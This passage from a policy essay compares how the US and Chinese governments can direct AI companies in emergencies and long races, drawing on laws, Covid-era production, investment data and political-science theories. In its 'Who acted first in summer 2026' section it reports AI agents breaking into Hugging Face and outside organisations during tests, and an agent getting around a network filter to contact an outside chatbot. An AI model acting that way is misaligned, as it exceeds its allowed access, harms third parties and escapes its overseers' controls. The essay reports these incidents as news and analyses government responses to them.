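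Joel Dodge, an expert quoted by Courthouse News, said the government had never used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe or to dictate its terms of service. No court considered whether the Act allows these demands, because the administration had apparently dropped the threat by 27 February, according to Lawfare, and chose the supply-chain designation instead.

The Act might still have worked quickly. Refusing an order is a crime, so Bullock expected a company to comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can take only days to get. The Pentagon already had working copies of Claude, and changing the contract terms would have taken no time. Retraining would have taken longer and depended on engineers who might not have wanted to do it.

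### Seizing a company

A president who wanted more control than a contract gives might try to take over an AI laboratory. On 8 April 1952, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. Steelworkers were about to strike, and he feared a stoppage would leave troops in Korea short of weapons. The Defense Production Act then allowed the president to requisition property, but the government considered the procedure too slow.

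On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, that the president could not seize the mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution. The companies got their mills back and the workers went on strike. Congress let the requisition power in the Act expire the following year. When war has begun or is imminent, another law still allows the president to take over manufacturing plants that refuse military orders, but it would be hard to justify applying it to a company whose main assets are its staff and its models' weights.

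A president who seized OpenAI without a new law would probably lose in court. But Truman kept the steel mills he seized in 1952 for 55 days, because a higher court let him hold them after a trial judge had ruled against him. Officials could copy a model's weights in far less time, and they would still know what they had learned even if a court later ruled against the seizure.

### China's mobilisation and intelligence laws

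China's National Defence Mobilisation Law, in force since July 2010, covers people as well as property. The legislature's Standing Committee decides on a general or partial mobilisation. If a threat is urgent, the State Council (China's cabinet) and the Central Military Commission can take the necessary measures and report to the Standing Committee at the same time. Officials can then require companies to convert or expand production. They can also requisition equipment and premises, but must return them and pay compensation. Men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 can be called on for defence service, so engineers at an AI developer would have less freedom to walk out than their American counterparts.

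Beijing has never publicly ordered a mobilisation under this law, so how quickly it would work in practice is unknown. Officials' existing influence over companies may matter more than the law's broad wording, because it lets them make many demands without ordering a mobilisation.

The National Intelligence Law of 2017 applies in peacetime too. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" intelligence work in accordance with the law, and Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request that help. American officials have cited these articles as proof that Huawei would have to spy for Beijing if asked. Chinese officials reply that the law does not require companies to break the laws of other countries. The American concern is reasonable, because a company that thought a request unlawful would have no practical way to contest it. An intelligence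 agency could use the law to obtain data or technical help from DeepSeek quickly and in secret, but the law is poorly suited to reorganising what a company makes.

The Cairo Review argues that Beijing can compel cooperation more easily than Washington, but that compulsion does not produce the best models. The Covid-19 pandemic is a rough test of this argument because both governments urgently needed companies to make similar goods.

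### Masks, ventilators and vaccines

China's daily mask production rose about twelvefold in February 2020, from fewer than 10 million on 1 February to 116 million on 29 February, according to its planning agency. The state oil company Sinopec built production lines for the filter fabric, while private manufacturers such as the carmaker BYD and the electronics maker Foxconn began making masks. Part of the increase came from factories reopening after the Lunar New Year holiday, since China could already make about 20 million masks a day before the outbreak.

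Besides issuing orders, Chinese officials arranged cheap loans and promised to buy surplus masks, which removed much of the risk for companies that invested in new machines. But not every official cooperated. The city of Dali seized a shipment of masks on its way to Chongqing, which was suffering a worse outbreak.

In the United States, President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act on 27 March to make General Motors produce ventilators. GM was already working on them with Ventec, a small manufacturer, and had announced its production plans earlier that day. The order therefore did not start the work, though it may have sped up the federal contract. GM signed that $489 million contract on 8 April, shipped its first ventilators on 17 April, three weeks after the order, and finished all 30,000 by the end of August.

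A ventilator has hundreds of parts and can kill a patient if it fails, so comparing it with an ordinary mask is unfair. N95-type respirators, which filter much better than ordinary masks, are a closer match. China made 1.66 million medical respirators of this type on 29 February, or about 50 million a month at that rate. The American company 3M alone was making about 35 million N95s a month in the United States that spring. China's advantage was therefore much smaller for respirators, which are harder to make, than for ordinary masks.

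Vaccines make the American system look better. The US government agreed in advance to buy doses from several competing companies, including Pfizer and Moderna, whose vaccines used messenger RNA (mRNA), a technology no approved vaccine had used before. Regulators authorised both vaccines in December 2020, after trials showed they were about 95% effective against symptomatic disease. China approved a vaccine from the state-owned company Sinopharm the same month. It used inactivated virus, a much older method, and the company reported 79% effectiveness. China did not approve an mRNA vaccine of its own until March 2023.

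These results suggest that government orders work well for redirecting familiar production, while contracts and competition are better for creating something new, but several facts complicate that conclusion. Pfizer's vaccine came from BioNTech, a German company, and Pfizer took no American money for its development. Moderna benefited from years of publicly funded research. China also had companies competing to develop vaccines, including the privately owned Sinovac, and it started vaccinating some workers in July 2020, before trials had finished. The American government used the Defense Production Act to give vaccine contracts priority. Much of the difference may reflect what companies in each country already knew how to do.

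In AI, serving an existing model to a new customer or freeing up computing power resembles making more masks, while training a model with new abilities is more like developing a vaccine. If the pattern holds, Beijing would have an advantage in the first few weeks of an emergency, as long as its companies already had what it needed. It could not count on DeepSeek matching the best American model by a certain date just because it ordered the company to.

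### Who acted first in summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security test, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. The companies took the first known steps to stop further attacks.

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) reports that the company concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and took steps to contain them. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted its external cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

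No published federal order required these pauses. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September, and on 30 September an official confirmed a wider investigation by the Federal Trade Commission. Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. An investigation can lead to penalties but does not stop a training run. The White House accord, signed on 29 September, was voluntary.

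In June, the US government took Fable 5 offline in an evening over a jailbreak that Anthropic called minor. Fable 5 was a released model, and officials could restrict who used it. The summer's attacks, by contrast, came from tests inside companies, to which export controls are less suited. The Defense Production Act is mainly a way to get things made, and no US law clearly lets officials order a developer to stop training a model. President Trump also said repeatedly that he did not want to put brakes on AI.

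We can't rule out private requests from officials, and companies that had seen what happened to Fable 5 had a reason to act before being ordered to. The pauses did not prevent another incident on 20 September, when an OpenAI agent in training got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then suspended training and other work involving tools for its most capable models.

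The main obstacle to a fast government response may be a lack of information. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to discover that its own agents had carried it out, and officials outside the company would probably have taken longer. Beijing might learn of such an incident sooner if a party secretary or state-appointed director reported it. But no comparable incident at a Chinese developer is publicly known, so there is no Chinese response to compare with the American one.

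### How long companies took to comply

The table counts the days between each government's demand and the company's compliance, using the cases for which there are reasonably clear dates.

| Government and company | Demand | Result | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Alibaba | End exclusivity (10 April 2021) | Accepted the decision the same day | 0 |
| China, Ant | Correct its payment business (12 April 2021) | Overhaul ended 7 July 2023 | 816 |
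| China, large technology companies | Avoid or justify buying H20 chips (August 2025) | Sales very low by October | Unclear |
| China, Manus and Meta | Undo the sale (27 April 2026) | Manus independent on 1 September | 127 |
| US, Nvidia | Stop unlicensed H20 exports (9 April 2025) | Stopped shipping | About 0 |
| US, Intel | Replace its chief executive (August 2025) | He stayed; Intel agreed to give the government shares about two weeks later | Never |
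| US, Anthropic | Accept "all lawful uses" (24 February 2026) | Refused | Not by early December |
| US, Anthropic | Block foreign access to two models (12 June 2026) | Disabled both that night | 0 |
| US, OpenAI | Limit the launch of GPT-5.6 (date unpublished) | Limited launch on 26 June 2026 | Unknown |
| US, Nvidia | Reinstate Jensen Huang (first suggested 16 November 2026) | Board voted on 22 November | 6 |

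How quickly companies complied depended more on the type of demand than on the country. Companies in both countries could stop selling or offering something within a day, while Ant and Manus needed months or years to reorganise. On this evidence, Beijing is not clearly faster at stopping a company from doing something. It is more likely to be faster when a company strongly objects, as Anthropic did in February, because a Chinese company could not realistically go to court and carry on as before. None of the cases involved an order to an AI developer to build something new, which might be the most important demand in a real emergency.

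Ten cases are too few for a meaningful average, and they were included because they attracted publicity. The starting dates are also debatable. Alibaba accepted its punishment at once, but it had been under investigation for 107 days and had time to prepare. Nvidia's directors had their own reasons to bring Huang back.

The table omits companies that complied without leaving a public record, such as one in Hangzhou or San Francisco whose founder dropped a product after one phone call from an official. Such cases are probably more common in China, where officials publish less and companies have more reason to stay silent, so the table may well understate how fast Beijing can redirect its firms.

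## Which government can mobilise its firms better for a long race

Speed matters less in a long race than in an emergency, because a government that needs six months to win over a reluctant company loses little over a decade. Progress depends more on how much money, computing power, electricity and skilled labour companies have, and on how widely the rest of the economy uses what they build. China's government can plan some of these things years ahead, while the United States has far more private money and better chips.

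### What China can plan

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan for the country to lead the world in AI by 2030, and officials are still working towards that date. In the United States, Trump cancelled Biden's main AI order on the first day of his second term.

Chinese leaders call their method the "new whole-of-nation system". Under the original system, officials concentrated the planned economy's scientists, money and factories on a few projects, including China's first atomic bomb, tested in 1964, and its first satellite, launched in 1970. In the new version, the state still sets the goals and pays part of the cost but relies on companies and markets for much of the work. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 to use this system for AI, especially for advanced chips and basic software.

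Electric cars are a better precedent for AI than the nuclear bomb, because the state was the bomb's only customer and hardly cared about the price. Scott Kennedy of CSIS estimated that the Chinese government gave the electric car industry $231 billion of support between 2009 and 2023, and by 2024 about half of the new passenger cars sold in China were electric or plug-in hybrids. State funds have had less success with advanced chips. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. But Chinese chipmakers, unlike carmakers, have had to work without the best foreign equipment.

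Planning has helped China most clearly with electricity. China's reserve margin, the generating capacity it has beyond peak demand, has never fallen below 80%, according to The Next Web (2026), whereas decades of underinvestment in the American grid could hold back new data centres. Some of China's spare capacity is wind and solar power, which operators can't switch on when they need it, but a Chinese developer is still less likely than an American one to wait years for a grid connection. The Chinese developer's main problem is getting enough chips to use the power.

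### How well the Chinese state picks AI companies

A government that wants to help an industry for years also has to choose which companies to fund. Chinese governments at every level do this through venture funds, which buy shares in young companies. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, identified 1,863 of these funds, with $912 billion of capital for all industries. Much of the money passes through other funds first, so the economists followed shareholdings through four layers until they could link more than 90% of it to particular companies. They found that the funds had put $184 billion into 9,623 AI companies between 2000 and 2023. (Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* gives the number of recipients as 1.4 million, but that is the number of all registered companies whose stated business includes AI or something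 related.)

Government funds chose companies that looked weaker. At the time of investment, companies with private backers had produced about three times as much AI software as those with government backers. By the end of 2023, the government-backed companies had increased their output by around 500%, growing faster than the privately backed ones.

Private investors also seemed to notice which companies the state chose. Of the 4,115 companies that received both government and private money, about 71% received government money first. Private money was more likely to follow when a government fund had invested in the company directly rather than through another fund, particularly if the company had little software to show. Beraja and colleagues suggest that officials may be good at finding promising companies in places with few private investors, or companies that suit future policy.

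These results are better than the reputation of Chinese state investment would suggest, but measuring by growth rate favours the government funds. A company that starts with one program grows by 500% by writing five more, while one that starts with three has to write fifteen. The companies with private backers still produced more software in total. Private investors may also follow state money because they expect the state to protect the company, and that protection does not improve its technology. The economists say more evidence is needed on whether the returns justify the cost.

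The study also covers robotics, facial recognition and "big data" and ends in 2023, so it is weak evidence about developers of language models. DeepSeek became famous without state money, and other strong companies may prefer to avoid it too. In a field experiment, Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2024) found that Chinese private-equity managers generally disliked investors with government ties, and that the best-performing managers disliked them most. If AI founders feel the same, the state will often have to choose from companies that private investors have passed over.

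### Private money in the United States

American AI companies can raise money without the state selecting them. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* puts private investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion for American AI companies and $12.4 billion for Chinese ones. The main published figures for the two countries measure different things.

| Money | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| US private investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | Private investors' money for AI companies, not big companies' spending on their own data centres |
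| Chinese private investment, 2025 | $12.4 billion | The same |
| Chinese government funds, 2000–2023 | $184 billion | Direct and indirect investments in companies, with a broad definition of AI |
| US federal government, 2013–2024 | $20.4 billion | AI contracts and research grants, not shareholdings |

Stanford HAI warns that the private investment figures probably understate China's total because they leave out government funds. If the Chinese funds made all of their $184 billion of investments since 2015, when their spending on AI began to grow steadily, they invested about $22 billion a year. Adding that to China's private figure would reduce the American lead from 23 to 1 to about 8 to 1. The state and private figures cover different years, and state spending may have risen since 2023, but it would have to be many times higher to close the gap.

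China's private investment figure for 2026 should be much larger. DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion in October, more than all the private investment that Stanford HAI counted in China in 2025, although some of DeepSeek's money came from state-backed institutions. Stock-market investors have also become keener. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January and $65 billion by mid-July, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

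In a long race, AI firms need sales as well as investment to pay for the next model. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. This is partly because most of them give their best models away, and partly because of a price war in a market with more than 1,100 language models. A Bloomberg Intelligence analyst quoted in Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* thinks the Chinese industry may not make a profit until 2030. But Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, sees the crowded market as a strength, because China has dozens of capable developers while the United States has three champions.

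Chinese state funding has not been very steady, even though a state can keep paying for strategic reasons when private investors lose confidence. Governments set up an average of 238 venture funds a year from 2013 to 2018 and only 115 a year after that, as growth slowed and the rules tightened. The funds depend partly on land sales, which have fallen in the property slump, and the campaign against Ant, Alibaba and Didi had discouraged the private investors who might have made up the shortfall.

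### Researchers and the Genesis Mission

80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and many of them went on to work in the United States. Those in California can change employers easily because the state does not enforce most non-compete agreements. For example, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and built it into OpenAI's main rival.

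This advantage is shrinking. Stanford HAI finds that the United States is becoming less able to attract AI talent from abroad, and more Chinese researchers are staying at home. Washington made the problem worse in September 2025, when Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which American technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners.

The closest American counterpart to the whole-of-nation system is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI models. The mission aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. In December, 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, signed agreements to take part.

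In the Genesis Mission, as in the Chinese system, the government picks the problems and companies supply much of the technology. But the companies volunteered, and an executive order cannot provide new money, so the programme's size depends on what Congress gives the Department of Energy each year. The programme also mainly applies AI to science. It may help developers by giving them access to expert users and difficult problems, but it will not pay for their next models. The department could help them more by providing sites for data centres, and in July 2025 it chose four of its own sites for this.

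### What wars show about democracies and mobilisation

Political scientists have long debated a similar question about war. David Lake argued in 1992 that democracies have an advantage because voters limit how much officials can take for themselves, which leaves a richer economy to draw on and makes citizens more willing to support a war. Democracies also tend to join forces against a common threat. By Lake's count, they had won about four-fifths of their wars against autocracies since 1816.

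Dan Reiter and Allan Stam also found a democratic advantage in *Democracies at War* (2002), calculating that democracies had won 93% of the wars they started. They attributed this to elected leaders choosing wars they expected to win, since they could lose office after a defeat, and to soldiers from democracies fighting with more initiative. They rejected the idea that democracies won by producing more, because they found no sign that democracies put more of their economies into a war.

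Alexander Downes challenged this result in 2009. Reiter and Stam had left out draws and had counted countries that joined a war later as starting it or being its target. When Downes included the draws and put the joiners in a separate group, he found no significant link between democracy and victory. President Johnson, for instance, escalated the Vietnam War although he doubted he could win it. Michael Desch goes further and argues that the balance of power decides most wars and the type of government hardly matters.

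The Soviet Union and the United States had very different economic systems, and both mobilised for the Second World War. After the German invasion of 1941, Soviet officials moved about 1,500 large factories east within months. The economic historian Mark Harrison estimates that the war soon took around 60% of Soviet output, and civilians went hungry. The American share peaked at a little over 40%, but the American economy was much larger and still growing. The US government stopped civilian car production, paid for new factories and offered private companies profitable contracts. In 1944 American companies built about 96,000 military aircraft, more than twice as many as the Soviet Union built. The Soviet Union also relied on American trucks and food.

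Most of this was familiar production, like making masks in 2020. The Soviet Union did much worse in computing, which was a longer race and a more inventive one. In 1969 it agreed with its allies to build computers compatible with IBM's System/360, which IBM had announced five years earlier. This let them use existing software but made it very hard to overtake IBM. (Chinese AI companies have a better chance of escaping that trap, because they compete fiercely with one another and sell abroad.)

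Only part of this applies to software firms. Building data centres and power stations is like building aircraft factories, and a state that can direct land, steel and credit has an advantage there. That advantage may not extend to research, as the Covid-19 vaccines suggested. Lake's arguments about wealth and allies apply fairly well. Private capital pays for most American AI, and American chip controls would fail without the help of the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan, whose companies make essential equipment or the chips themselves. Reiter and Stam's explanation applies less well, because a government cannot delay entering the AI race until it is sure of winning.

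### How far behind Chinese models are

In late November 2026, the leading public American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. The best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware. An 18-point gap is hard to interpret, so researchers often convert such gaps into months by estimating how long ago American models had the abilities that a Chinese model has now.

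CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's testing body, estimates how far Chinese models lag American ones by giving every model a capability score *c* and every test question a difficulty score *d*. It assumes that the probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(*d* − *c*)), so a model has an even chance when its capability equals the difficulty. CAISI finds the scores that best fit the test results and compares Chinese models with earlier American ones. Using this method, it placed DeepSeek's V4 Pro level with GPT-5, an estimated lag of eight months. It later judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months.

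Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found a lag averaging seven months since 2023 and ranging from four to 14. Tom's Hardware reports that Epoch has since put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

Bloomberg Intelligence, by contrast, put the gap at only 3% in October, based on scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for an Anthropic model on a set of tests called LiveBench. Both results can be right, because two models that answer most questions correctly will have close scores even if one is much better at harder work. The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. V4 Pro looked only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek selected, while CAISI's set included private tests that no developer could prepare for.

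Rankings can also change within weeks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July but ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A lag of six to eight months is therefore the most reasonable estimate for late 2026, although it covers only released models.

### Why the gap is not a verdict on either system

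The gap is not good evidence about the two systems because their companies have very different resources. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours, partly because of its export controls. Z.ai reportedly postponed releases after Washington's November restrictions on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. A lag of only six to eight months could therefore mean that Chinese developers are using their chips exceptionally well.

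But Chinese developers also benefit from being behind. They can avoid approaches that have already failed elsewhere, and they can train on the answers of American models, as three American security agencies accused them of doing in September. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls this "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding close behind the leader. It estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if its developers could not follow American ones so closely.

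The chip controls therefore make China's system look worse than it is, while imitation makes it look better. Nobody can measure either effect precisely enough to say how the system would perform without them. Beijing also caused part of the chip shortage by keeping Nvidia's H200 chips out of the country, so some of the lag reflects the Chinese state's own choice. The controls show that Washington and its allies can slow a rival, which is a different strength from being able to mobilise American companies.

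### Invention or use

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the gap between the best models matters less than most people think. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he examines general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which many industries can use. He argues that a country gains power from such a technology by spreading it through the whole economy over decades, rather than by inventing it first or dominating one new industry. This requires many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to their own workplaces.

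Ding's main example is the United States before the First World War. Germany led in chemicals and had many of the best scientists, but American companies were better at spreading machine production across many industries, partly because American colleges trained so many mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, but the United States made wider use of computers and stayed ahead.

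China's government seems to share Ding's view of what matters. In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI Plus" plan to bring AI into research, industry, public services and government. The plan's target is for more than 70% of people and organisations in key fields to be using AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. According to JPMorganChase, the main difference between the two countries' strategies is that the United States concentrates on building the best models and China on widespread use. *Two Loops* (2026), published by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that China's free models reinforce its dominance in industry.

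Some evidence suggests that China is well placed to mobilise its firms for a long race. It installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, and its companies were among those that increased their use of AI fastest in 2025. The United States ranks only 24th in the share of its population that uses generative AI, at 28.3%. But a robot that repeats the same weld may not use AI, and fast growth is easier from a low starting point.

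Ding himself was doubtful about China. In a 2023 article he found that it ranked much lower for spreading technology than for inventing it, and compared it to the Soviet Union, whose scientific achievements had led many observers to overestimate its economy. His data are older than AI Plus and DeepSeek's free models, which have made adoption cheaper. But AI Plus's targets may encourage officials to install AI whether or not it is useful. For example, the 70 "AI employees" that a district of Shenzhen announced count towards the target even if the human staff get no more done.

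The main objection to Ding's argument is that AI, unlike electricity, may speed up its own development. AI models already write much of the code that their developers use to build new ones. If this speeds up research enough, a lead of six months could grow before the rest of the economy has time to adapt, and the American focus on building the best models would be the better strategy. If it does not, both countries will have years to copy each other's models, and the advantage will go to the country that learns to use them well in its factories, hospitals and offices.

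## What the cases mean for theories that treat a state as one actor

In the disputes over Anthropic, Manus and Nvidia's chips, officials contradicted one another, and companies sometimes refused officials' demands or found ways round them. Yet writers on the AI race often say that China will catch up, or that the United States will refuse to slow down, as if each country were one person. Theorists who treat a state as a unitary actor simplify on purpose, so the important question is when the simplification leads to wrong answers.

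### What the assumption buys

Kenneth Waltz, the founder of the neorealist school of international relations, assumed that states are unitary actors whose only motive is to survive. He wanted to explain why states in similar positions behave alike despite their internal differences, so he set those differences aside. He left it to theories of foreign policy to explain why states in similar positions behave differently.

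Treating a state as one actor also makes some difficult problems easy to solve. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) gives the example of Thomas Schelling's work on nuclear deterrence, which concluded that no rational government would strike first if each side could still retaliate after being hit. Schelling reached this conclusion by calculation, without studying past wars or knowing who sat in either cabinet.

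The recent record gives Waltz some support. The United States and China have very different institutions, yet both have restricted the trade in AI chips, taken shares in technology companies and intervened to keep important technology at home. But Waltz never meant his theory to predict whether a particular company would obey a particular order.

### Three ways to read the same moves

Allison thought that most analysts assumed, without noticing it, that a state acts as a single actor. In the 1960s the Soviet Union was building expensive missile defences while seeking better relations with Washington, and American officials struggled to find one aim that explained both. The combination is puzzling only if a single actor chose both policies.

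Allison compared foreign policy to a chess game that an observer can follow only on a screen. The observer would naturally assume that one player is moving the pieces to win, as in Allison's rational policy model. After several games, the observer might suspect that separate organisations are each moving their own pieces by routine, as in his organisational process model, or that several players with different aims are bargaining over every move, as in his bureaucratic politics model.

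The American government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 is hard to explain as the strategy of a single actor. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. By June the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model against Chinese networks. Also in June, the Commerce Department cut off access to Fable 5, although Anthropic says the department's testing body had judged the model's safeguards very strong. In November the administration reportedly planned to name Anthropic a national champion, while two federal courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon had treated the company lawfully.

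The Pentagon excluded the supplier of Mythos while the NSA was reportedly using it, and it makes little sense for one actor to call a supplier a security risk while relying on it for secret work. The overlap matters because events months apart could reflect a change of policy rather than a divided government. Punishing and rewarding the same company does not by itself prove division either, since a government can do both on purpose.

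The organisational model explains more. The Commerce Department already used a type of letter to stop exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and it used the same type on a chatbot. The bureaucratic model draws attention to individuals such as Emil Michael, who negotiated the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic and called the company a risk in a memo he wrote. The Cairo Review describes another sign of disagreement, in which the Commerce Department published a page announcing that xAI, Google and Microsoft had joined its voluntary testing programme, then soon took it down.

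Allison's players are officials, but companies also took part in these decisions. Amazon's report, for instance, prompted the order against Fable 5. The Cairo Review expects that cloud providers may become something close to regulators, so control over releases would depend on the developer, the cloud provider and the government.

Allison's models have had many critics. *Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) examined their internal logic and concluded that they "require substantial reformulation". *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Bernstein) argued that even the revised 1999 edition of Allison's book did not explain the crisis. The models are therefore more useful for raising questions about a decision than for predicting one.

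### Strong states and divided ones

In the 1970s the political scientists Peter Katzenstein and Stephen Krasner asked how far governments could impose their aims on their societies. Katzenstein compared six rich democracies and found that officials in Japan and France could intervene in particular industries and companies, while those in the United States and Britain relied more on measures that affected the whole economy. Krasner called the United States a weak state, but thought it could act like a strong one when the White House and the State Department made the decision with little interference from Congress or business.

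By this standard, the U.S. government has become stronger. It now has a veto over plant closures at U.S. Steel and can shut down one company's AI model in an evening. Peter Gourevitch identified a weakness in such classifications in *Second Image Reversed* (1978). He called much of this work "apolitical" because it described the structure of a state but not who controlled it or what they wanted. The American constitution did not change in January 2025, but a new president took office who wanted to use government power over companies quite differently.

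Even in China, which looks like a strong state, government decisions can require long negotiations. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg found this in the 1980s when they studied how China made decisions about energy, including the Three Gorges Dam. Ministries and provinces often have the same rank, and bodies of equal rank cannot give each other orders. A project can therefore stall until the officials reach an agreement or a top leader settles the matter. Scholars call this system "fragmented authoritarianism".

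Chinese agencies still contradict one another. Customs officers and other officials reportedly gave conflicting instructions about Nvidia's H200 chip. The commerce ministry said it was unaware of the planning agency's reported travel restrictions on Manus's founders, though that may have been a polite refusal to comment. Local governments also act on their own. Wuhan allowed driverless taxis before there was a national liability law, and Dali seized masks meant for Chongqing.

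The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The China Model* describes several principal-agent problems in China. Chinese leaders have to keep their agencies working together, and the agencies have to motivate and monitor companies and regional officials. The Atlantic Council's *Investigating China's economic coercion* warns American policymakers that the party's command over Chinese companies "is not ironclad".

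The degree of fragmentation varies, though. In April 2021 several agencies moved against Alibaba, Ant and other internet companies within four days, because top leaders had made their wishes clear. The Chinese state probably most resembles a single actor on the few questions its leaders are watching at the time.

### Norris's five conditions

The political scientist William Norris offers a more exact way to judge when a state controls its firms. In *Economic Statecraft with Chinese Characteristics* (2010), the thesis behind his 2016 book, he treats the state as a principal and the company as its agent, and argues that five conditions determine how much control the state has.

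- **Goals:** Control is easiest when the company already wants what the state wants, or can pursue its own aims at the same time.
- **Market structure:** Officials struggle to monitor a large number of companies, but a monopolist can defy them because they have nobody else to turn to. An industry with a handful of firms, up to five or six, is the easiest to direct.
- **Unity of the state:** A company can play officials off against each other when ministries, levels of government or political factions disagree.
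- **Reporting relationship:** The state has more control if it owns the company, appoints its managers or finances it.
- **Relative resources:** The state needs enough money, staff and expertise to check what the company is doing and enforce its wishes.

Jiakun Jack Zhang, who reviewed the book, says Norris treats market structure and state unity as the most important of the five conditions. The table applies all five to Beijing's attempt to limit purchases of the H200 and to the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" of Claude.

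| Condition | China and buyers of the H200 | The Pentagon and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | In conflict: developers wanted the better chips | In conflict over two limits on use |
| Market structure | Favourable: a few large buyers | Mixed: few suppliers, and Claude was hard to replace quickly |
| Unity of the state | Weak: agencies gave different instructions | Weak: other officials wanted to work with Anthropic |
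| Reporting relationship | Mixed: private firms, some with state-appointed directors in subsidiaries | Distant: a contract and no shares |
| Relative resources | Mixed: the state controlled the ports, but firms could rent chips abroad | Unfavourable: Anthropic knew the model best and hardly needed the money |
| Result | Few direct purchases, many ways round | Anthropic refused |

Norris's conditions suggest partial control in the Chinese case and very little in the American one, which matches what happened. But it is easy to make five broad conditions fit a known result. Raj Verma's *Book Review* (2016) makes a similar objection to Norris's account of the China National Petroleum Corporation in Sudan, finding only circumstantial evidence that the state controlled the company. The company was rich, and China had no oil ministry to supervise it. Verma also argues that if Beijing had controlled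 bank lending, its 2009 stimulus would not have produced so many bad loans. This is less convincing because banks that lend on political orders may well make bad loans.

The Fable 5 case is a harder test of Norris's theory. When the Commerce Department demanded in June that Anthropic block foreign users, the company was as rich, expert and independent as it had been in February. There is little sign that the government was more united, since other departments had not formally reviewed the order. Yet Anthropic obeyed within hours. The main differences were that the government was only demanding that Anthropic stop doing something, and that Anthropic could have faced criminal charges for refusing. Norris mentions enforcement when he discusses resources, but his five conditions don't include the penalty for refusing or the company's chances in court.

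Taken alone, his point about market structure implies, surprisingly, that Washington should find its AI industry easier to direct than Beijing does. The United States has about four leading frontier developers, while China has dozens of capable ones.

Norris also describes a paradox in which a state needs control over its companies to make much use of its economic strength, but controlling them too closely makes the economy less efficient and reduces that strength. A theory that assumes full control leaves out this loss, so it will overestimate what a government gains by tightening its control over AI companies.

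### Who is racing in an AI race?

The best-known formal model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman first published in 2013. In their model, *n* teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures how much the teams dislike one another's success.

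Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all start from the same level of safety, *s*. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *δ*, its chance of winning rises by *δ*/*μ*, and winning is worth *es* more to it than losing. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has only made its own AI more dangerous, lowering its payoff by *δ*. The gain and the loss balance when *es*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses *s* = *μ*/(*ne*), or full safety if that figure is above 1.

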